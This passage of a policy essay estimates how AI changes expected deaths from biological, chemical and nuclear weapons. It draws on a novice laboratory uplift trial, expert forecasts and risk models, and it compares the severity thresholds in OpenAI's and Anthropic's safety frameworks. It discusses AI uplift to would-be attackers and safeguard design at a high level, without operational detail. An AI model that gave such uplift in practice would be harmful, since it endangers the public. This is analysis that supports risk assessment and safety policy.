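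The reply is much weaker for extinction. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.01% by 2100, or about once in 780,000 years, and the biorisk experts put it a hundred times higher. Experience with ordinary risks doesn't help anyone choose between these forecasts. The objection therefore applies fully to a policy that depends on that choice, especially if most of the policy's value comes from lives in the distant future.

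Better disease surveillance and faster vaccine development are worthwhile under either forecast, because they would also save lives in natural pandemics. The value of measures that only make deliberate misuse harder depends on how likely someone is to attempt an attack and how much the measures would lower the chance of success.

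## What AI changes for each kind of weapon

A safety team at an AI company is mainly concerned with added risk, the expected deaths that would not occur without AI. If an attack would kill D people and AI raises its yearly probability from p₀ to p₁, then:

added expected deaths per year = (p₁ − p₀) × D

Suppose a pandemic would kill 50 million people and AI raises the chance that someone starts one from 0.01% to 0.02% a year. AI then adds 5,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill 34 million people and already has a 1% chance of happening each year. If AI left that chance unchanged, it would add no expected deaths from nuclear war. If AI raised it to 1.02%, it would add 6,800 a year, more than in the pandemic example, even though AI doubled the chance of a pandemic and made nuclear war only 2% more likely.

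AI may also change the death toll. The added risk is then p₁D₁ − p₀D₀, where D₀ and D₁ are the tolls without and with AI, and it can be zero or negative. If AI doubled the chance of an epidemic but faster vaccines halved its toll, expected deaths would stay the same. The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to *Great Britain*, a government text reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as access to their models.

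### Material and skill

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have all depended heavily on human expertise and physical inputs, as Bajema and Zarka (2026) observe in *Revolution or Evolution*. AI can supply some of the expertise but none of the physical inputs, so its effect depends on which of the two an attacker lacks.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is usually the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities that inspectors and satellites have a good chance of detecting. A small group could learn a great deal of physics from an AI system and still be unable to build a bomb without this material. AI might help such a group more with stealing it. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes meetings at which nuclear security experts counted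 the theft of usable material among the most severe outcomes. The experts also said that judging how much AI helps with the weapons themselves requires classified information, and that the physical and computer security of nuclear sites is easier to study. An AI system that is good at breaking into computers could threaten that security even if it had no information about bombs.

AI advice does not give an attacker more poison, so it does not raise the upper limit on deaths from a chemical weapon. It could increase the share of the poison that reaches people in lethal doses, or help more groups carry out an attack. A lack of skill limited Aum Shinrikyo. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that the cult had enough sarin to kill hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, and that poor planning kept the toll to 14. Better advice might have made that attack much deadlier,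 but it could not have raised the toll to millions.

Biological weapons require little material, so skill is a larger part of the barrier to making them than it is for nuclear or chemical weapons. This is the main reason to expect AI to change biological risk the most. It doesn't depend on contagion, so it applies to anthrax as well as to smallpox.

Some of the skill is also tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people acquire by practising in a laboratory, often beside someone who already has it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that access to information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm, since someone must also physically make and release a biological agent before anyone is hurt. It concluded that the public chatbots of the time added little to what the internet already offered. That conclusion is out of date because models have improved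 a great deal since, but access to information is still only one part of the chain.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on whether AI can replace laboratory experience comes from a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

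The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% range for the ratio between the groups is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

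Other results slightly favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they designed after seeing the results, suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going more than it helped them finish.

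The models performed much better alone than novices did with their help. On portions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong, experts scored 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", and a beginner has little means of telling. In the trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

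The UK's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The finding about plans is easy to reconcile with the Massachusetts trial, because many participants there failed at the later stage of carrying out the work. The finding about laboratory tasks is harder to reconcile, although people can succeed at single tasks without being able to complete a whole sequence.

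It is unclear whether the trial makes real attacks look easier or harder than they would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and let people practise each task separately. Both choices made the work easier than it would be in a real attack. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, and the models are now more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models released in 2026, and a result from one could change this assessment more than any survey.

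Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about people with some training, since a resentful virologist starts much closer to success. When companies asked experts to probe recent models, the models generally sped up experts' work but tended to confuse beginners. Yet American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, and hardly any of the recipients have attacked anyone. If attacks are rare mainly because few people want to start an epidemic, removing the skill barrier would raise the probability of an attack by much less than the number of newly capable people suggests.

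### What forecasters expect from AI

The trial measured uplift, the help that AI gives someone beyond what other tools provide. Converting uplift into added risk requires an estimate of how much more likely an epidemic becomes, and so far the only way to get that estimate is to ask people.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That increase amounts to at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by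 April 2025.

If the experts had meant their answer literally, they should then have put the risk at about 1.5%. No later survey covers the same people, but the institute soon asked another group a similar question. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the novice trial were known. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, although AI had passed the test by then and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have differed, but people may also overestimate how much a test result will alarm them because they notice how much the test leaves out only once the result arrives.

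The second group also expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than the trial found. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% without it would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off despite their expertise, forecasting 40% with AI and 30% without. When 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

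Parry and colleagues then considered a stronger result, in which 25% of novices in a future trial succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the novices' success rate roughly doubled the expected chance of an outbreak. That seems sensible, because a deliberate epidemic also requires someone who wants to cause one and an agent that spreads, and some outbreaks would be accidents that don't involve novices.

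### From test results to deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, sets out the steps from a capability test to an estimate of deaths. Its model covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. For each type of person, such as people with biology doctorates or bachelor's degrees in science, the model uses the number of people, the share with the necessary skill, the effect of law enforcement and other defences, and the share who would try in a given year. It combines these with the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

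Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people plan an attack competently. The number of people able to carry one out rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because Righetti assumes that a newly capable graduate is less likely to attempt an attack than someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000. These are medians from a simulation, so they do not exactly equal the probability multiplied by the median toll of 2.5 million.

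The 90% range for the total with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, a factor of about 250. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave somewhat lower medians, with 8,000 expected deaths a year in the AI scenario, and a range about as wide.

The table gives the yearly probabilities from these three projects, which do not all cover the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's two surveys cover any large epidemic that people cause, and the second explicitly includes accidents, while Righetti counts only attacks by lone individuals and very small groups.

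| Source and assumption about AI | Without it | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
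| Parry and colleagues: AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4 points |
| Righetti: 10% more science graduates can make a complex virus, and AI helps plan attacks | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.85 points |
| Righetti's reviewers, same assumption | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |

A transmissible agent's high casualty ceiling matters because expected deaths equal these increases in annual probability multiplied by the death toll. An increase of one percentage point means 1,000 more expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people, but 25,000 if it kills 2.5 million. For a company deciding what to work on, the safeguards row matters as much as the others, because the experts judged that ordinary precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

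Every "with it" figure depends on an assumption about what AI can do, and the novice trial does not support the one in Righetti's scenario. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the effect of AI between a decrease of about 10 percentage points and an increase of about 7. The scenario assumes an increase of 10 points, which is outside that range even though the trial's tasks were easier than making a whole virus. Righetti was also one of the trial's senior authors, so the estimate of 12,000 deaths is best read as a warning about a capability to watch for. The models of mid-2025 did not have that capability, and it is an open question whether current ones do.

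### Broader surveys and reports

The largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers AI risks of every kind. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. That risk and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks were rated highest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that both estimates fell to about 12% when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical precautions.

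These percentages are much higher than the forecasts for epidemics, but they are weak evidence about biological risk. The weapons category includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as well as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so nobody can extract a figure for pathogens from it. An event also counts as catastrophic if it costs more than $100 billion, even if it kills no one.

The experts' estimates look too high. Even with precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, 5% each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap, which lowers this figure, and Saeri and colleagues describe the answers as a summary of belief rather than real-world frequencies. The study is reasonable evidence that AI experts take weapons seriously, but it can't be used to decide whether to put biology ahead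 of chemistry.

Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That result depends on the limits of the tests as well as on what the models can do, and a cautious company may act on it without believing that the danger is real. The report has a chapter on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear weapons, which fits the argument about material but doesn't support ranking biological risks above chemical ones.

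Axios also says that almost every AI leader it asks in private names a pathogen as their greatest worry. These leaders may know of test results that outsiders haven't seen. But they are not specialists in biological weapons, and they have probably all read the same essays, so their opinions may not be independent.

### The objection to a pandemic-only focus

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) think concern about pandemics has crowded out everything else. Writing in *Time*, they say AI safety work concentrates on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organised groups. They also argue that testing whether a model helps with viruses reveals little about other weapons, since making a chemical weapon or a non-transmissible agent involves different steps. A model could therefore pass every pandemic-related test and still give dangerous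 help with other weapons. They want more attention to threats that are less apocalyptic but more probable.

Whether AI would add more deaths through the more probable threats depends on how much it raises the chance of an epidemic. To match Righetti's figure of 12,000 added deaths a year, AI would have to cause more than two extra chemical attacks a year on the scale of Halabja, where up to 5,000 people died. That is very hard to believe. But if AI adds only 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, the expected toll is 250 added deaths a year, and one extra attack like Halabja every 20 years would match it. The laboratory evidence does not rule out an effect on epidemics that small.

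Anthrax supports Hersman and Nelson's argument better than sarin does, because skill is a large part of the barrier to an attack and published estimates of the deaths from one attack range from tens of thousands to millions. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, AI would need to raise its yearly probability by only 0.25 percentage points to add 250 expected deaths a year. Righetti agrees that anthrax and state programmes need separate analyses.

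Their complaint about states applies most strongly to nuclear war. If a war caused 34 million immediate deaths, raising its annual probability by 0.035 percentage points would add 12,000 expected deaths, as many as Righetti's scenario. AI could raise the probability without helping anyone build a bomb, for instance by contributing to a false warning or leaving leaders less time to check one. Nobody knows whether AI will make war more likely, or whether any increase would exceed 0.035 points. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting in California where more than 100 experts considered both kinds of weapon. It argues that AI will affect the two differently, and that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability but specialists in weapons and conflict are needed to judge when it creates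 a real danger.

An AI company has little influence over most of what could start a nuclear war, so it might still sensibly spend more effort on biology. That reason is much weaker for putting pandemics ahead of chemical weapons and anthrax, because the worry with those is also that someone will ask a chatbot for help. Hersman and Nelson say that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic without saying whether the same models could help with a chemical attack. Such a company may be right that the added chemical risk is small, but outsiders cannot check.

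## How AI safety policies use severity to rank these weapons

AI companies that worry about misuse often publish policies stating which model abilities would make them add safeguards or halt development. Each policy needs a severity threshold, the level of harm at which a risk counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI and Anthropic use quite different thresholds, and the difference affects which weapons their policies can sensibly cover.

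In these policies, the companies mostly give reasons other than casualty ceilings for putting biology first. OpenAI ranks biological weapons above chemical ones on severity, but neither company's policy compares a pathogen with a nuclear weapon. If the companies put biology first because a pathogen has a higher casualty ceiling than a nuclear weapon, one would expect them to explain that here.

### OpenAI's two levels of biological risk

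OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five conditions: there is a plausible route to severe harm, the capability can be tested for, the harm could exceed the threshold, the same kind of attacker could not have caused that harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

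Biological and chemical weapons together form one of three tracked categories. The others are cyberattacks and the ability of AI to improve itself.

The condition about immediate or irremediable harm fits a gas attack better than an epidemic. Gas harms people within minutes or hours, but an epidemic leaves weeks or months to respond. An epidemic meets the condition only if the response is far from adequate. OpenAI seems to expect an inadequate response, since it writes that there are "few available societal safeguards" against a dangerous new agent.

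OpenAI sets two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help with creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI associates this level with more likely and more frequent terrorist attacks. A model reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete every step of producing a biological threat on its own. OpenAI mentions the possibility of millions of deaths at this level.

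The High level therefore mostly concerns how likely an attack is, while the Critical level mostly concerns how many people it would kill. A model could reach the High level and add many expected deaths by making attacks more likely, without making any single attack deadlier.

OpenAI illustrates the Critical level with a new agent as severe as those in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a category it describes as "high mortality, ease of transmission". This is the closest OpenAI comes to the argument about contagion. The description is slightly misleading because the CDC's top category includes anthrax as well as smallpox. A new agent resembling either would seem to qualify, although only one resembling smallpox could start an epidemic.

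OpenAI promises to add safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It has not announced a model at the Critical level for biology, but it has for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported that the company had paused a significant number of training and testing jobs for a model called Astra until they met stricter security requirements. It also said that OpenAI would develop the framework further. In September the company was still using the framework, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level.

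### Biological tests as a substitute for chemical ones

In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI says it will build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats but give priority to biological tests, because biological threats have "higher potential severity." It will use the results to decide whether a model has reached the High or Critical level for the whole category.

The claim about severity is well supported, even for agents that don't spread from person to person. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an anthrax warhead would kill hundreds of times as many people as a chemical one. OpenAI could therefore keep this order of priority even if no pathogen were contagious. The footnote is evidence that severity affects OpenAI's priorities, but not that OpenAI relies on the contrast between bombs and epidemics.

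Severity is also a better reason for putting more effort into biological tests than for using them in place of chemical ones. A biological test can warn of chemical danger only if models become dangerous in biology no later than in chemistry. If a model learns to help with chemical weapons first, it could give dangerous advice about them while its biological results still looked safe. The relative death tolls of the two weapons don't help predict which ability comes first.

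Hersman and Nelson complain about this gap. It may be harmless if general scientific skill improves at about the same rate in both fields, but a company would have to run some chemical tests to find out.

### Why nuclear weapons are on a separate list

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories, which cover risks it is still learning to assess. It said that the information and expertise needed to make a working nuclear weapon are extensive and classified, so nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It added that a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment that an AI model can't supply.

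These reasons concern how likely AI is to help and whether OpenAI can measure the help, not how many people a nuclear weapon can kill. OpenAI writes that nuclear risks are probably of "substantially greater severity", apparently than radiological ones, and gives this as its reason for researching nuclear risks first.

OpenAI uses severity to rank biological weapons above chemical ones and nuclear weapons above radiological ones, but not to compare biological weapons with nuclear ones. Its main list includes chemical weapons and leaves out nuclear ones, so it can't be a ranking by casualty ceiling.

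Some safeguards still apply to nuclear weapons, even though they are on the research list. OpenAI says it trains its models not to help with high-risk questions about building weapons and tests how well they refuse. It also plans to consult the US government about stronger measures if a model shows dangerous ability.

The nuclear category covers only models that help someone develop or obtain a nuclear weapon without being detected, so it excludes models that make nuclear war more likely in other ways, such as by contributing to a false warning.

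Some nuclear risks, such as help with hacking the computers that protect nuclear material, may also fall under the cyberattack category. OpenAI mentions the hacking of military and industrial systems in its description of the Critical level for cyberattacks, although it has not said that Astra threatens nuclear sites. Where nuclear weapons appear on a company's list is therefore a poor guide to how much effort the company puts into preventing nuclear harm.

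### Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 groups chemical and biological weapons together, with one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but Anthropic does not specify a number of deaths.

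Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it in place of a leading specialist, one of only a few hundred, whom they would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be capable of causing consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

Even the roughly seven million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported are more than a thousand times OpenAI's threshold, if "thousands" means a few thousand. The companies are measuring slightly different things, because OpenAI's threshold applies to its whole framework and Anthropic's comparison applies only to new weapons. "Consequences" could also include economic damage, so a disease that killed fewer people might still qualify.

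Anthropic includes chemical weapons in this threshold, but it is hard to see how one could meet it. At the First World War's average of about 1.4 tons of gas per death, killing seven million people would take nearly ten million tons. Modern nerve agents are much more poisonous, but even at 8,000 deaths per attack, the Office of Technology Assessment's highest estimate, it would take 875 attacks. To meet the threshold, a new poison would have to be quite unlike any chemical weapon on record. The comparison with COVID-19 therefore fits transmissible agents much better than chemical weapons, although Anthropic does not mention contagion in the threshold.

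One measure Anthropic plans at this level is to identify the most worrying threats and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to them early. This too suits an epidemic better than a gas attack, because early detection can prevent most of the deaths from an epidemic but can do less for people who have already breathed in a lethal dose of gas.

Taken literally, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons would exclude almost every chemical attack. Anthropic says that it generally uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The gas attack on Halabja killed up to 5,000 people but did not destabilise global systems. Anthropic could reply that an attack's political effects may be far greater than its death toll suggests. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and led to the war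 in Afghanistan. That is a reasonable argument for including chemical weapons, but it depends on how governments react and makes the number of deaths a poor measure of severity.

Earlier versions of the policy covered more weapons. A copy from May 2025 shows that Anthropic then had thresholds for all four CBRN classes. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, one of these thresholds, added that March, concerned help to the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the change log in the current version does not explain why radiological and nuclear weapons have no threshold of their own. The lack of a threshold does not show that Anthropic expects these weapons to kill fewer people.

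Anthropic's current policy still mentions weapons development in general, as one of several fields in which the company thinks fully automated research could threaten international security. For now, though, Anthropic tests only whether its models can automate research on AI.

The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons also carry firmer commitments than some other parts of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections at those thresholds whatever its competitors do. These protections include automated filters on what the model will answer, controls on who can use it without those filters, and measures against theft of the model. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold for new weapons to match the danger it had in mind more closely, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change.

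### A lower threshold for legal purposes

OpenAI also uses a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* than in its main policy. The framework covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

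The lower threshold brings all four CBRN classes within the document's scope, but OpenAI's priorities hardly change. It still builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, tests biology first because of its higher potential severity, and says that nuclear weapons are hard to study outside a classified setting. Its definitions of CBRN capability levels beyond minor help mention only biological and chemical threats.

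A severity threshold can therefore determine which weapons a company must consider without determining how much work it does on each. OpenAI lowered the threshold from thousands of deaths to 50 and reached the same order of priority. It probably would have done so at any threshold low enough to include chemical weapons, since its reasons for postponing work on nuclear weapons don't depend on the threshold.

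Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate documents, and its main policy does not adopt the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Both companies therefore use at least two meanings of "severe" or "catastrophic", so a claim that a weapon "meets the threshold" is ambiguous unless it specifies which meaning applies.

### Which weapons pass each threshold

The table applies three thresholds to the tolls recorded or estimated for each class of weapon. It puts the scale of COVID-19 at seven million deaths, the lowest of the usual figures. Every row except the last is for a single device or attack.

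| Weapon | More than 50 deaths | Thousands of deaths | Seven million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological weapon | Uncertain | Unlikely | No |
| Chemical weapon | Yes | Yes, but not by much | No |
| Non-transmissible pathogen | Yes | Yes in estimates, but not in any recorded attack on a city | Not in published estimates for one attack |
| One nuclear device | Yes | Yes | Possibly, for the largest ever built |
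| Transmissible pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 50 deaths, nearly every class of weapon qualifies, so the threshold is no reason to treat transmissible pathogens differently from sarin. Even a dirty bomb might qualify on cost, because contaminated land and buildings could easily lose $1 billion in value. A threshold this low helps ensure that a company considers all these weapons, but it doesn't help the company decide which to address first.

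Chemical weapons fall close to a threshold of thousands of deaths. The attack on Halabja would meet it if "thousands" meant 2,000 but not if it meant 6,000. OpenAI also counts grave injuries. In the First World War, gas injured about 14 people for each one it killed, so an attack that killed 140 would injure about 2,000 at the same ratio. Whether OpenAI would count such an attack as severe would depend on how many of those injuries were grave.

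A threshold of seven million deaths excludes chemical weapons and a single anthrax attack, for which the highest published estimate is three million. A nuclear device would meet it only if it were one of the largest and exploded over an enormous city. This threshold separates transmissible pathogens from every other weapon used once, as one would expect from the argument about casualty ceilings.

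Death tolls alone do not set biological weapons apart from nuclear war. The 34 million immediate deaths in Princeton's simulated nuclear war exceed even the higher estimates for COVID-19, and that figure excludes later deaths from famine. A company that justified its priorities by the seven-million threshold alone would have to include nuclear war and could leave out chemical weapons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does this, and the policy would make little sense for a chatbot company, whose models are more likely to receive a request for help with a poison than to start a war.

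Whether a threshold applies to one attack or to a campaign also matters. Three anthrax attacks at the top of the estimated range would kill nine million people, so a campaign could pass a threshold that a single attack could not. OpenAI's legal document avoids this ambiguity by referring to a single incident. Anthropic refers to the events that a weapon could cause, which leaves more room for interpretation.

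Past attacks by small groups fall below every threshold in the table. The Tokyo subway attack and the anthrax letters, the best-known attacks of the kind these policies aim to prevent, did not reach even the 50-death threshold. The policies are instead based on estimates of what better-equipped attackers could do. This is a sensible way to plan for a new danger, but it makes a company's choice of estimates as influential as its choice of threshold.

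### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold of 50 deaths does not distinguish a chemical attack that would kill 100 people from a pandemic that would kill ten million. Suppose the attack has a 10% chance of happening in a decade and the pandemic has a 0.1% chance. The attack is a hundred times more likely, but its expected toll is ten deaths, compared with 10,000 for the pandemic. Ranking them only by their chance of passing the threshold would put them in the wrong order.

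A higher threshold corrects this but can exclude too much. Under the power law for terrorist attacks cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, about one attack in seven kills more than 50 people and only one in 2,600 kills more than seven million. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to seven million would therefore exclude all but about one in 370 of the attacks that had qualified, though those remaining would account for 96% of expected deaths.

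That formula greatly exaggerates the deaths from past attacks. In the table based on historical records, most deaths instead come from attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, all of which a threshold at COVID-19's scale would exclude. A policy that considered only harms on that scale would be right if the tail is as heavy as the power law implies, but otherwise it would ignore most of the deaths it could prevent.

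OpenAI avoids part of the difficulty by combining a fairly low threshold with an order of priority based on severity. It also says in its legal document that it estimates both the severity and the probability of CBRN harm, but the document describes what a model can do without giving death tolls or probabilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether biology would still come first if OpenAI ranked these weapons by the expected deaths its models add.
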